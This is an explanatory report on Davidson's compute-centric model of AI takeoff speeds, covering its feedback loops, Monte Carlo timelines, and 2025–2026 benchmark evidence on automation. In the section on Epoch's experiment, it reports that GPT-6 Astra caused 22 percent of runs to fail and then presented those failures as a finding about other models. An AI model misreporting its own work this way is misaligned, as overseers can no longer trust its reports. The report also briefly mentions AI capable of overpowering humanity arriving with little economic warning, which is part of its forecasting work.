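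This loop can be slow even while it accelerates. In the model, the assumed delay between finishing a design and releasing the chip is one year, with a range from zero, for designs that existing production lines can print, to 2.5 years, for those that need a new factory. The new chips then add to the existing stock gradually. If a year's production normally adds a quarter to the world's computing power, a chip design that is twice as good adds half, whereas an algorithm that is twice as good has the effect of doubling the whole stock. Automating the factories takes longer still. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, chip production will probably be the last of the loops for AI to automate and has the longest delays.

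These delays also limit how fast the loop can accelerate growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capabilities can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation of chips takes at least a year to design and make, ten years allow at most ten generations, however large the gain from each. Growth could still be faster than exponential. The usual test, whether r exceeds 1, leaves out this limit because it assumes each improvement feeds back instantly. Ord's argument is about AI research in general, but it applies most strongly to chips because manufacturing sets a high minimum time for each loop.

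The model also makes returns diminish more steeply as chips approach physical limits. Each tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar is about 7.4 orders of magnitude above what a dollar could rent when Davidson wrote, so r would fall by about 0.7 with each tenfold gain. r would need more than five such gains to fall to 1.4, the level at which the loop stops accelerating. A limit that distant hardly changes the simulation's results, but a nearer one would change them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits, and lower their own estimate of r somewhat for that reason.

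### How much equipment holds back

Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs, without any additional machines, buildings or laboratories, would raise world output about 6-fold and the pace of chip research about 100-fold. He calls these wild guesses and says the evidence behind them is only weakly relevant.

The task formula shows how much depends on them. With unlimited cognitive labour, only the equipment term remains:

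maximum gain = (equipment's share)^(1/ρ)

Equipment's share is 50 percent in the wider economy and 30 percent in chip research. A sixfold gain in the wider economy requires a ρ of about −0.4, and a 100-fold gain in chip research requires about −0.26. Both values imply weaker bottlenecks than the −0.5 the model uses between cognitive tasks.

| ρ between equipment and cognitive work | Maximum gain in output | Maximum gain in chip research |
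|---|---|---|
| Davidson's guesses | 6 times | 100 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 11 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| −2.3 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

The last row uses the value that Jones and Tonetti chose for tasks across the American economy. If that value also held in chip laboratories, unlimited AGI would less than double the pace of research until someone built more equipment. The 100-fold figure is more fragile, because a small change in ρ changes it a lot. It would be easier to defend if AI could replace many physical tests with simulations, and harder if most of the difficulty lies in getting a production line to work.

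Equipment wouldn't stay fixed for long, because higher output pays for more of it. In the model, the added equipment speeds up growth at first, but this effect fades once cognitive work is so plentiful that adding more hardly raises output. After that, growth depends on general technological progress, whose rate is fixed in advance in the model, so AI can't speed it up. Davidson considers this growth unrealistically slow, because he expects that billions of AGIs could design robot factories that could copy themselves within a year. This limitation mostly affects the years after AGI, so it changes forecasts of world output more than forecasts of how long takeoff lasts.

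### From world output to training budgets

The second loop works through money. Without the bottlenecks between tasks, the model's formula for world output is

output = equipment^0.5 × human labour^(0.5 × (1−f)) × AI labour^(0.5 × f)

If AI labour grows at 100 percent a year, it adds 50 × f percentage points to output growth. The model assumes that each extra percentage point of output growth adds one point to the growth of world chip spending. For example, if AI lifts output growth from 3 to 5 percent, chip spending grows at 24 percent instead of 22.

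AI's contribution equals those 22 points when 0.5 × f is 0.22, or f is about 45 percent. Below that level, decisions to spend more on chips affect training budgets more than economic growth does. Bottlenecks raise the threshold. More recent growth rates, 52 percent for chip spending and 248 percent for effective compute, give a threshold of 42 percent, so the errors in Davidson's inputs don't change the conclusion.

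The one-for-one rule is cautious because companies would probably direct AI towards making chips before most other goods, which would raise chip spending faster than total output. Other omissions make it less cautious. *GATE*, for instance, includes frictions that slow investment and limits on energy supply, either of which could keep a larger budget from increasing compute.

The wider economy could also matter before 45 percent, if its contribution is enough to make the combined feedback loops accelerate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, with each sector's discoveries helping the others and rising output paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent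 automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. But Ord's argument about delays casts doubt on results like this one, which give a date for infinite growth. The simulation also starts from complete automation of software research, which laboratories have not reached.

### The combined effect

With all the loops switched on, Davidson finds that takeoff is about 2.5 times shorter. The figure summarises several pairs of simulations, and the effect varies a good deal between them:

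| Scenario | Takeoff without AI's help | Takeoff with it | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 16.5 years | 3.7 years | 4.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 14.0 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 63.6 years | 15.7 years | 4.1 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 2.3 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 46.5 years | 27.0 years | 1.7 |

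Measuring takeoff by research tasks instead of tasks in the whole economy gives smaller effects, from 1.5 to 3.2. In the aggressive scenario, rising spending alone crosses the gap in under a year, so AI has little time to speed anything up.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Davidson reports these median doubling times from his random draws:

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar | World output |
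|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

In the last two years, algorithmic efficiency doubles at nearly the same pace as FLOP per dollar, so the high returns to chip research largely make up for its slow start. The FLOP-per-dollar figures describe newly designed chips, and the total stock of chips improves later. The growth in the output column is probably too fast, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work.

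### Signs of the loops in 2025 and 2026

AI has made small contributions to chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip, although the company's ordinary design software found the same saving later in the process. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software used to train Google's Gemini models. Google could use the faster software on chips it already had, but it needed a new chip to use the simplified circuit.

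FLOP per dollar has improved faster than the model predicted. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold growth a year since 2023 means a doubling every 1.7 years, compared with every 2.5 years for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. The model predicted progress would slow during the 2020s because annual spending was growing more slowly than the accumulated total. With an r of 5, the observed pace would require cumulative research to grow 8 percent a year.

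AI's own research need not be the cause of today's 1.7-year doubling time. Davidson had noted that research on AI chips alone is a smaller and probably faster-growing field than the semiconductor research he counted, and that chipmakers can gain a lot by tailoring chips to AI. In his simulations, a doubling time of 1.7 years occurs between two and five years before full automation. Today's doubling time is only weak evidence that full automation is that close, because AI's own research produces much of the speed-up in the simulations.

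Output statistics are a poor test of the model's second loop so far. The loop requires AI to do work that raises output, but spending on AI, such as building data centres, also adds to GDP.

The model also predicts only small gains from AI's work at low levels of automation. One percent of cognitive tasks is worth about half a percent of world output, so AI that did 3 percent of them everywhere would add about 1.5 percent, probably spread over several years. Slow adoption of much more capable AI could have the same effect on output statistics. Investors' expectations have meanwhile driven 3.5-fold annual growth in training budgets, and an extra percentage point of output growth would have raised growth in chip spending only from 52 to 53 percent.

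The chip loop should be easier to detect once AI does a large part of the research. If AI doubled annual chip research, cumulative research would grow at 10 percent a year instead of 5, and the doubling time of FLOP per dollar would fall from 2.8 years to 1.4. Buyers would see the difference in new chips after a production delay of a year or so. Attributing it to AI would also require knowing how much the chip companies had increased their own research spending.

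## The dates and takeoff lengths the 2023 model produced

Davidson's simulation reaches full automation in about 2044 when all the feedback loops are on and every input is at its best-guess value. AI can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks from about 2039, so takeoff lasts about five years. The run assumes a training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude. Takeoff is shorter than the eight years calculated by hand because AI does part of the research and increases the economic output that funds it.

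Davidson sets these results beside those of Bio Anchors at three levels of difficulty, with a wider gap for each higher requirement:

| Training requirement | Gap in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors date | Full Takeoff Model date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The newer dates are 5, 6 and 12 years earlier than those in Bio Anchors. Davidson gives the last difference as 8 years, so at least one of his figures for that case must be wrong. The comparison also understates the change, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is easier to reach than full automation. Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending. In the central case, other features of the newer model slow progress and offset two of these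 eight years, leaving a difference of six.

### Ten thousand random runs

Davidson was unsure about nearly every input, so Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo analysis. Each input has a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. The exception is the training requirement, which is drawn from the adjusted Bio Anchors distribution.

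The inputs are also correlated. If spending on algorithm research grows quickly in a run, spending on chip research usually does too. High training requirements tend to come with wide gaps and slower growth in spending. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which would make extreme results too common.

Some combinations of requirement and gap contradict what AI could do in 2022. If the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20 percent of tasks at 10²⁶ FLOP and its first tasks at 10²⁴, because the code places the first tasks 1.5 times the gap below the full requirement. The largest training run of 2022 had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so AI would already have been able to do about 4 percent of the world's cognitive work. Davidson therefore discards draws that put existing AI above 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This mostly removes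 draws that pair a wide gap with a low requirement, so the median gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four.

The page *Monte Carlo analysis* on the model's website gives the full results:

| Percentile | AI can automate 20 percent | AI can automate 100 percent | Takeoff in years, whole economy | Takeoff in years, research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2024.8 | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10th | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
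| 20th | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 2088.2 | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 30.7 |

The two median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts only 2.9 years. These figures can differ because each median is calculated separately, and the run with the median value for one date may not have the median value for the other. Averages can be subtracted, so the average takeoff of 5.1 years is about the same as the gap between the average dates, 2046.5 and 2051.5. A minority of very long takeoffs pulls the average well above the median.

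The takeoff columns also leave out the 11 percent of runs in which full automation doesn't arrive before 2100. Those runs would probably have had long takeoffs, so the published lengths are somewhat shorter than they would be for all 10,000 runs.

Takeoff takes longer for research tasks than for the whole economy because it starts earlier. In the median run, AI can automate 20 percent of research tasks by late 2036, over a year before it can automate 20 percent of tasks across the economy, but it becomes able to automate all of both at about the same time.

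Takeoff is slow in 74 percent of runs by Christiano's definition, which depends on how fast world output doubles. The median time for annual growth in world output to rise from 5 to 20 percent is 2.4 years. Both results depend on the assumption that organisations use AI as soon as it is good enough, so they describe the technology better than they describe the economy.

Davidson repeated the analysis with the lower distribution of training requirements, which has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP. The median date of full automation is then earlier, at 2033.7, with 10 percent of runs reaching it by 2027.0 and 80 percent by 2044.1. The median takeoff falls to 1.7 years and the 90th percentile falls to 6.1 years.

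Takeoff is faster in these runs because a low compute requirement limits how wide the gap between partial and full automation can be, and because the largest training run's share of the world's chips can still rise further. The probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition also falls, to 49 percent.

By December 2026, nearly all of the earliest tenth of dates in this second analysis had passed without full automation. Removing only that tenth would move the median to about 2035.

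### Why other dates are in circulation

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the documentation on the same website, gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff length of 3.6 years, also counting only runs that reach AGI before 2100. The difference is too large to be due to chance, because with 10,000 draws, repeating the analysis should move the median date by only a few months and the median takeoff length by only a few weeks.

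The pages probably describe different versions of the model, which Epoch AI was still developing when the website opened. The published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, has 692 recorded changes and still has a "work in progress" notice at the top.

The website also counts the requirement in 2022 FLOP, while Davidson's summary uses 2020 FLOP. At his assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a 2022 FLOP is worth about 1.7 FLOP of 2020. Setting the requirement at 10³⁶ in 2022 FLOP rather than 2020 FLOP therefore makes AGI harder to train by only a quarter of an order of magnitude, or roughly half a year of progress.

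People often quote a third date, 2040, from the interactive version. It comes from a single run at best-guess settings rather than a median of random draws. In that run, AI can automate 20 percent of tasks by about 2036. The settings appear to include the trade between training and thinking time, which Davidson left out of his original best guess. Including it brings the dates forward by about five years, enough to explain why this run ends in 2040 instead of 2044.

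### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

One result surprises many readers. If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest run of 2022. Effective compute grows by 0.4 orders a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks. After that, AI's help doubles the pace to 0.8. With a gap of four orders, the first 7.5 orders take 18.8 years at the slow pace and the last four take 5 years at the fast one. Changing the gap gives:

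| Gap in orders of magnitude | Years before takeoff | Years of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.8 | 2.5 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 5.0 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 21.3 |

The total distance is the same in every row. Widening the gap by one order means that developers cover that order at the fast pace instead of the slow one, which takes 1.25 years instead of 2.5. Takeoff gets 1.25 years longer, but it starts 2.5 years sooner. In general, if D is the total distance and G the gap,

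years until full automation = (D − G) ÷ slow pace + G ÷ fast pace

This falls as G rises, provided that the pace really is faster during takeoff.

When the training-compute requirement varies, as it does across the random draws, the pattern reverses, and early AGI usually comes with a short takeoff because a low requirement produces both. The scatter of results can therefore suggest the opposite relationship between takeoff length and arrival date from the one a reader sees by moving the gap setting on the website.

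Part of the effect in the full simulation also comes from how the code sets requirements for easier tasks. It spaces them in proportion to the gap, so a wider gap lowers the requirements for everything below 20 percent, including the 6 percent level that triggers wake-up. If someone learned that the hardest tasks were a thousand times harder than they had thought, but kept their estimate for 20 percent at 10³² FLOP, they would raise the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to seven orders of magnitude. Wake-up in the simulation would then come about two and a half years earlier, even though they had learned nothing about easy tasks. With the requirements for easy tasks left unchanged, takeoff takes about 11 years, compared with 8.6 in the original code.

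The result also depends on changing only the gap, but whatever makes the gap wide might slow progress in other ways. If AI struggles with certain tasks because they depend on scarce knowledge or close cooperation with people, those tasks may also be tighter bottlenecks in research. Widening the gap and making the bottlenecks much stronger together can lead to a longer takeoff and a later AGI.

Davidson concludes from the model that AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, because with a wide gap, partly capable AI would arrive early and speed up the remaining progress. He also concludes that takeoff is unlikely to last decades unless AGI is extremely hard to train, because AI worth tens of trillions of dollars would attract a lot of investment and do a lot of research itself.

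The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the feedback loops. The second is weaker because the model leaves out data, and slow data collection could make takeoff long even if the compute requirement is modest.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which assumptions drive the results, Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others at their best guesses. He ranks them by their effect on takeoff length:

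1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much research slows down when more people or AIs work in parallel.
4. The returns to algorithm research.
5. How much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How strongly the tasks AI can't do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking time can replace training.

The third input matters because AI quickly adds an enormous number of researchers. If research output grows with the two-thirds power of the number of researchers, which is roughly Davidson's best guess, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes research about 22 times as fast. With an exponent of one-third, the same increase makes it less than five times as fast.

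In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer pointed out that changing one input at a time can be misleading, because an input might matter little when all the others are at their best guesses but a great deal when they take other values. For example, raising the share of chips used in the largest training run can close most of a gap of two orders of magnitude, but only a small part of a gap of eight. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and measuring how strongly each input correlates with the results across the random draws.

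Epoch AI calls the published test a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The training requirement and the gap would probably remain the top two in a more thorough test, since they determine how much compute must grow and are both uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The order of the other five could easily change.

### From the simulation to Davidson's own forecast

Davidson's personal forecast isn't an output of the model. He started from the random draws and adjusted them by eye for what the simulation leaves out:

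| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Davidson, whole economy | Simulation, research tasks | Davidson, research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The median hardly changes because he makes two adjustments in opposite directions. He raises the chance of a takeoff under one year from about 15 to about 25 percent to allow for a sudden jump in capabilities. For the other cases, he makes takeoff about 30 percent longer to allow for collecting data, putting AI to work in research, and moving people to new tasks. A 30 percent increase explains the rise at the 80th percentile from 7.6 years to 10, but not the full rise at the 90th, which it would bring only to about 16 years. His forecast for very slow takeoffs therefore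 includes some extra doubt about the model as a whole.

One reason for that doubt is that AI took decades to progress from the level of human beginners to that of the best players at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson concedes that this should make people sceptical of a model in which AI crosses the human range on most valuable work in under ten years. He suggests some ways to reconcile this history with the model. AI crossed the narrower range of professional players much faster. Spending on game-playing programs also grew more slowly, and the programs did not speed up their own development.

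A simpler model, in which AI advances along a single scale of intelligence, produces a faster takeoff of six months to two years. Davidson gives this model less weight because it ignores how unevenly AI's abilities develop.

His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reach a similar range by dividing distance by speed:

| Case | Gap in orders of magnitude | Orders crossed per year | Takeoff |
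|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The median speed of 1.3 consists of 0.8 from algorithms, 0.3 from spending and 0.2 from cheaper compute. Algorithms contributed 0.4 over the previous decade, so the estimate depends on AI roughly doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. The calculation is a useful check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, because Davidson chose the gap and the speeds based on the same considerations.

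### Delays in putting AI to work

The simulation has no delay between developing an AI and using it. If laboratories and firms take time to adopt new systems, weaker AI contributes less to research before its successor arrives, so AGI comes later and takeoff lasts longer. Davidson expects these delays to be short in AI research and chipmaking, where there are no retail customers to win over and fewer regulations to satisfy.

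Delays in adopting AI can also shorten takeoff, depending on how it is measured. If firms need five years to adopt a weak AI but only one year to adopt a strong one, the effects of both arrive closer together. Davidson accounts for some of this through the one-year limit in his definition of "readily perform", which narrows the gap.

The reviewer's objection to using a narrower gap in place of a delay is strongest when algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. Ten doublings then take just under two years, and infinitely many would take exactly two. If the time needed to put each improvement to work keeps every doubling to at least three months, ten doublings take three and a half years, and the explosive growth never happens. Narrowing the gap does not set such a minimum. To justify the substitution,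 Davidson would have to argue that delays shrink towards zero as AI approaches AGI. The reviewer thought this plausible but wanted him to state and defend it.

The objection is right, and Ord later made a similar argument about feedback loops in general. But for takeoff, delays of a few months matter mainly near the end. In the simulation's median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.2 years when full automation is two years away, and every 0.2 years (about ten weeks) when it is one year away. A three-month delay would therefore limit progress only in the last year or so. Longer delays in hospitals, schools or government would slow AI's economic effects more than research.

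AI capable of overpowering humanity might therefore exist before AI has actually added $10 trillion a year to world output, even though AI that *could* add that much would have come years earlier. Davidson considers this plausible, and economic statistics would then give little warning of it.

Davidson's forecast includes normal testing and gradual release but not an unusual effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe, such as holding back a system for more than six months. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, is a small example of what he left out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A single six-week delay by every developer would add only 4 percent to a three-year takeoff, but more than a third to the 0.3-year takeoff at Davidson's 10th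 percentile.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson also estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. His best guess is less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down. The slides contain a slightly more cautious estimate, that the transition would more likely than not happen within 12 months.

The main reason is the amount of research AGIs could do. They would increase the cognitive work going into algorithms at least tenfold, when human researchers alone were already doubling algorithmic efficiency about once a year. They would also start out well above human level at many tasks, because AI would have passed people at easier tasks long before matching them at the hardest one. By then AI would also have spent years helping to design chips and run the factories that make them, so the supply of compute would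 be growing quickly.

Davidson put the probability that algorithmic progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware at about 65 percent. He guessed that the acceleration would last for two to three orders of magnitude, enough to multiply the useful work from each chip about 300 times. Progress could be fast even without acceleration. If the quickest doubling takes one week and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the next four take 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, which gives a 16-fold improvement in 30 weeks.

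The estimate could be wrong if improvements have become much harder to find by the time AGI arrives, if experiments or long training runs slow research, or if a very low training requirement leaves too few copies of AGI. Davidson expects superintelligence to be possible within a year even with such obstacles.

Training time may be the hardest of them to get around. If each new generation needs a four-month training run, as in his example of the first AGIs, only three can be trained in a year. Reaching superintelligence within the year would then require three very large improvements, or changes that don't involve training a new system from scratch, such as better ways of using and extending the existing one.

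## Whether AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by 2025

Fewer than one in ten of Davidson's random runs had AI able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by the end of 2025. Checking whether AI actually reached that level requires combining evidence from sales, tests, usage and expert ratings, each of which covers only part of the definition.

### Four conditions

Davidson's definition of "readily automate" sets four conditions:

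1. The tasks make up at least 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by 2020 pay.
2. Handing them to AI would be profitable.
3. An organisation that made this a priority could finish within a year.
4. The world has enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does these tasks.

The 20 percent counts tasks that AI could automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. Each percent is worth about $500 billion a year, so 20 percent is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson estimated that the AI of 2023 could automate less than 1 percent, so reaching 20 percent by the end of 2025 would have required a more than 20-fold rise in two and a half years.

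### What AI earns

Customers bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI services in 2025, far less than the value of 1 percent of tasks. Sales have grown quickly since then, but probably not past $500 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute. Even if the whole industry's sales were ten times that, they would total only about $400 billion.

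Low revenue doesn't prove low capability, though, because the price of AI work can be far below the pay of the people it replaces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, used tasks that take $361 of an expert's time on average. GPT-5 attempted them for about 76 cents each, or 1/474 as much. At that ratio, AI could do $10 trillion of work for $21 billion, which is within the range of what the industry earned in 2025.

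Revenue therefore measures how much AI people bought and at what price. It excludes work that firms could profitably hand over to AI but haven't, and value that users get without paying for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they paid. That equals about a third of a percentage point on Davidson's scale, and some of that value comes from private use.

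### Expert-level results on set tasks

GDPval measures capability more directly. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing a report on an insurance claim. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

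For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the AI's work as good or better. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74 percent by February 2026. A version of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, achieved that score, so AI had passed parity with experts on this test by the end of 2025.

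OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent on GDPval for a later model. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first among newer models, but it compares models only with each other, not with people.

A high score doesn't settle whether using the AI is profitable, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a review took an expert 109 minutes on average, at a cost of $86. If the expert redoes every task on which the AI falls short, then

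expected cost = AI cost + review cost + (1 − success rate) × human cost

For GPT-5, with a success rate of 39 percent, this gives $307, compared with $361 for a person working alone. Applying the same formula to later scores gives:

| Success rate | Expected cost per task | Labour cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| 39 percent (GPT-5) | $307 | 15 percent |
| 74 percent (GPT-5.2 Pro) | $181 | 50 percent |
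| 84.9 percent (GPT-5.5) | $141 | 61 percent |
| 100 percent | $87 | 76 percent |

The table uses GPT-5's running cost for newer models too, which hardly affects the results while review costs a hundred times more than running the model. On these figures, AI was clearly worth using for such tasks by the end of 2025, but people still did half of the work. Even with a perfect model, they would still do a quarter of it as long as they kept checking the output.

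The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing results, or nearly 2 percent of all its attempts, as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. The calculation also leaves out the time managers spend reviewing people's work. Counting that time would make AI look better by comparison.

GDPval provides the least evidence about the third condition, the year of effort. Each task comes with all the information needed to do it, and OpenAI left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to people. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

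### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a harder test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average of 28.9 hours and $633 per project, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

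The best agent at the launch in late 2025 completed 2.5 percent of projects, and the best 2025 model in later tests, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 3.75 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newest scores, from July 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, or 38 of the 240 projects. No scores have been published for the stronger models released since.

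OpenAI's models have done far better on GDPval than on these projects:

| Model | GDPval, as good as an expert or better | Remote Labor Index, projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 percent | 1.7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 71 percent | 2.5 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 percent | 6.3 percent |

The two tests' settings differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. One reason for the gap is that the organisers chose projects whose results evaluators could inspect by eye or ear, so the index has a lot of video, 3D modelling and design, which are weak areas for AI. Another is that one bad part can ruin a whole project, as in the O-ring theory. Davidson counts subtasks, so the index probably understates AI's ability by his definition.

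Early scores may also have been too low because agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. In the July tests they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from better testing.

Profits are doubtful even with the newer setup. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and if it always used all of it, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the average client paid. Using AI would still make sense for anyone who could tell in advance which projects it would get right.

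The index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes projects that involve dealing with clients. It isn't weighted to match pay across the economy, so neither 2.5 nor 15.8 percent is an estimate of Davidson's percentage.

### Why expert scores can leave most of a job undone

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks focus on what is easy to measure. Tests that researchers can run quickly and repeatedly require clean tasks with clear endpoints, which are rare in ordinary work. AI can therefore match experts on these tests while its economic effects remain small.

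Suppose a consultant spends four hours finding out what a client wants and tracking down the data for a report, three hours writing it, and three hours revising it after the client's comments. A benchmark typically includes the data and a clear request, and scores the first draft. An AI with a perfect score has automated the writing, which is three of the ten hours.

Brand and Burnham make a similar point about GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In both, the AI gets one request, works alone and never has to consider a company's policies or other projects. They expect AI that scores highly to shift people's time toward planning, delegating and checking, as has happened in programming. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, although the tasks take people only about two hours. Tasks were also revised to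 make them harder for AI, so the irrelevant files may not be the only reason for the low score.

Epoch AI has since tested the argument on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI in October 2026 by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

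Existing benchmarks also leave out most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 benchmarks that together cover 924 of 18,797 occupational tasks, or 5 percent. Among health practitioners, they cover 12 of 89 occupations. The gaps are clear, even though Mercor, which built APEX-Agents, has a commercial interest in showing that more benchmarks are needed.

### Exposure estimates and usage data

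Exposure estimates cover the whole economy, but they rest on judgements, rather than tests, of what AI could do. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It finds that 42 percent of US jobs are exposed, but that AI could fully automate only about 1 percent.

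Exposure to AI weighted by pay, which is closer to Davidson's measure, is 40 percent of labour income. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 75.5 percent in office and administrative support to 2.6 percent in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance. Using the same underlying ratings, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated exposure at 20 percent of GDP, largely because he left out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent.

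A task can be exposed to AI without being profitable to automate. Arnon assumes that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of exposed tasks, so AI would affect just under 10 percent of current GDP. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision and may not apply well to language models. Still, reaching Davidson's 20 percent would require firms to profit from automating half of exposed work. Arnon expects the affected share of GDP to grow to only about 15 percent over two decades.

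Anthropic tracks how people use its Claude models by matching their conversations to the US government's list of occupational tasks. Its first large study, in early 2025, found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations. In 43 percent of the usage, they handed work over to Claude instead of working through it with the model.

These figures show that AI is useful across many kinds of work, but not how much of each task Claude completed, whether anyone used the result, or how many people still do the task by hand. They also exclude tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried using it for. Use has spread quickly since then, and Stanford HAI puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 percent of the population within three years of its launch. That total can include people who ask one question a month as well as people who have delegated half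 their job to AI.

### A researcher's week

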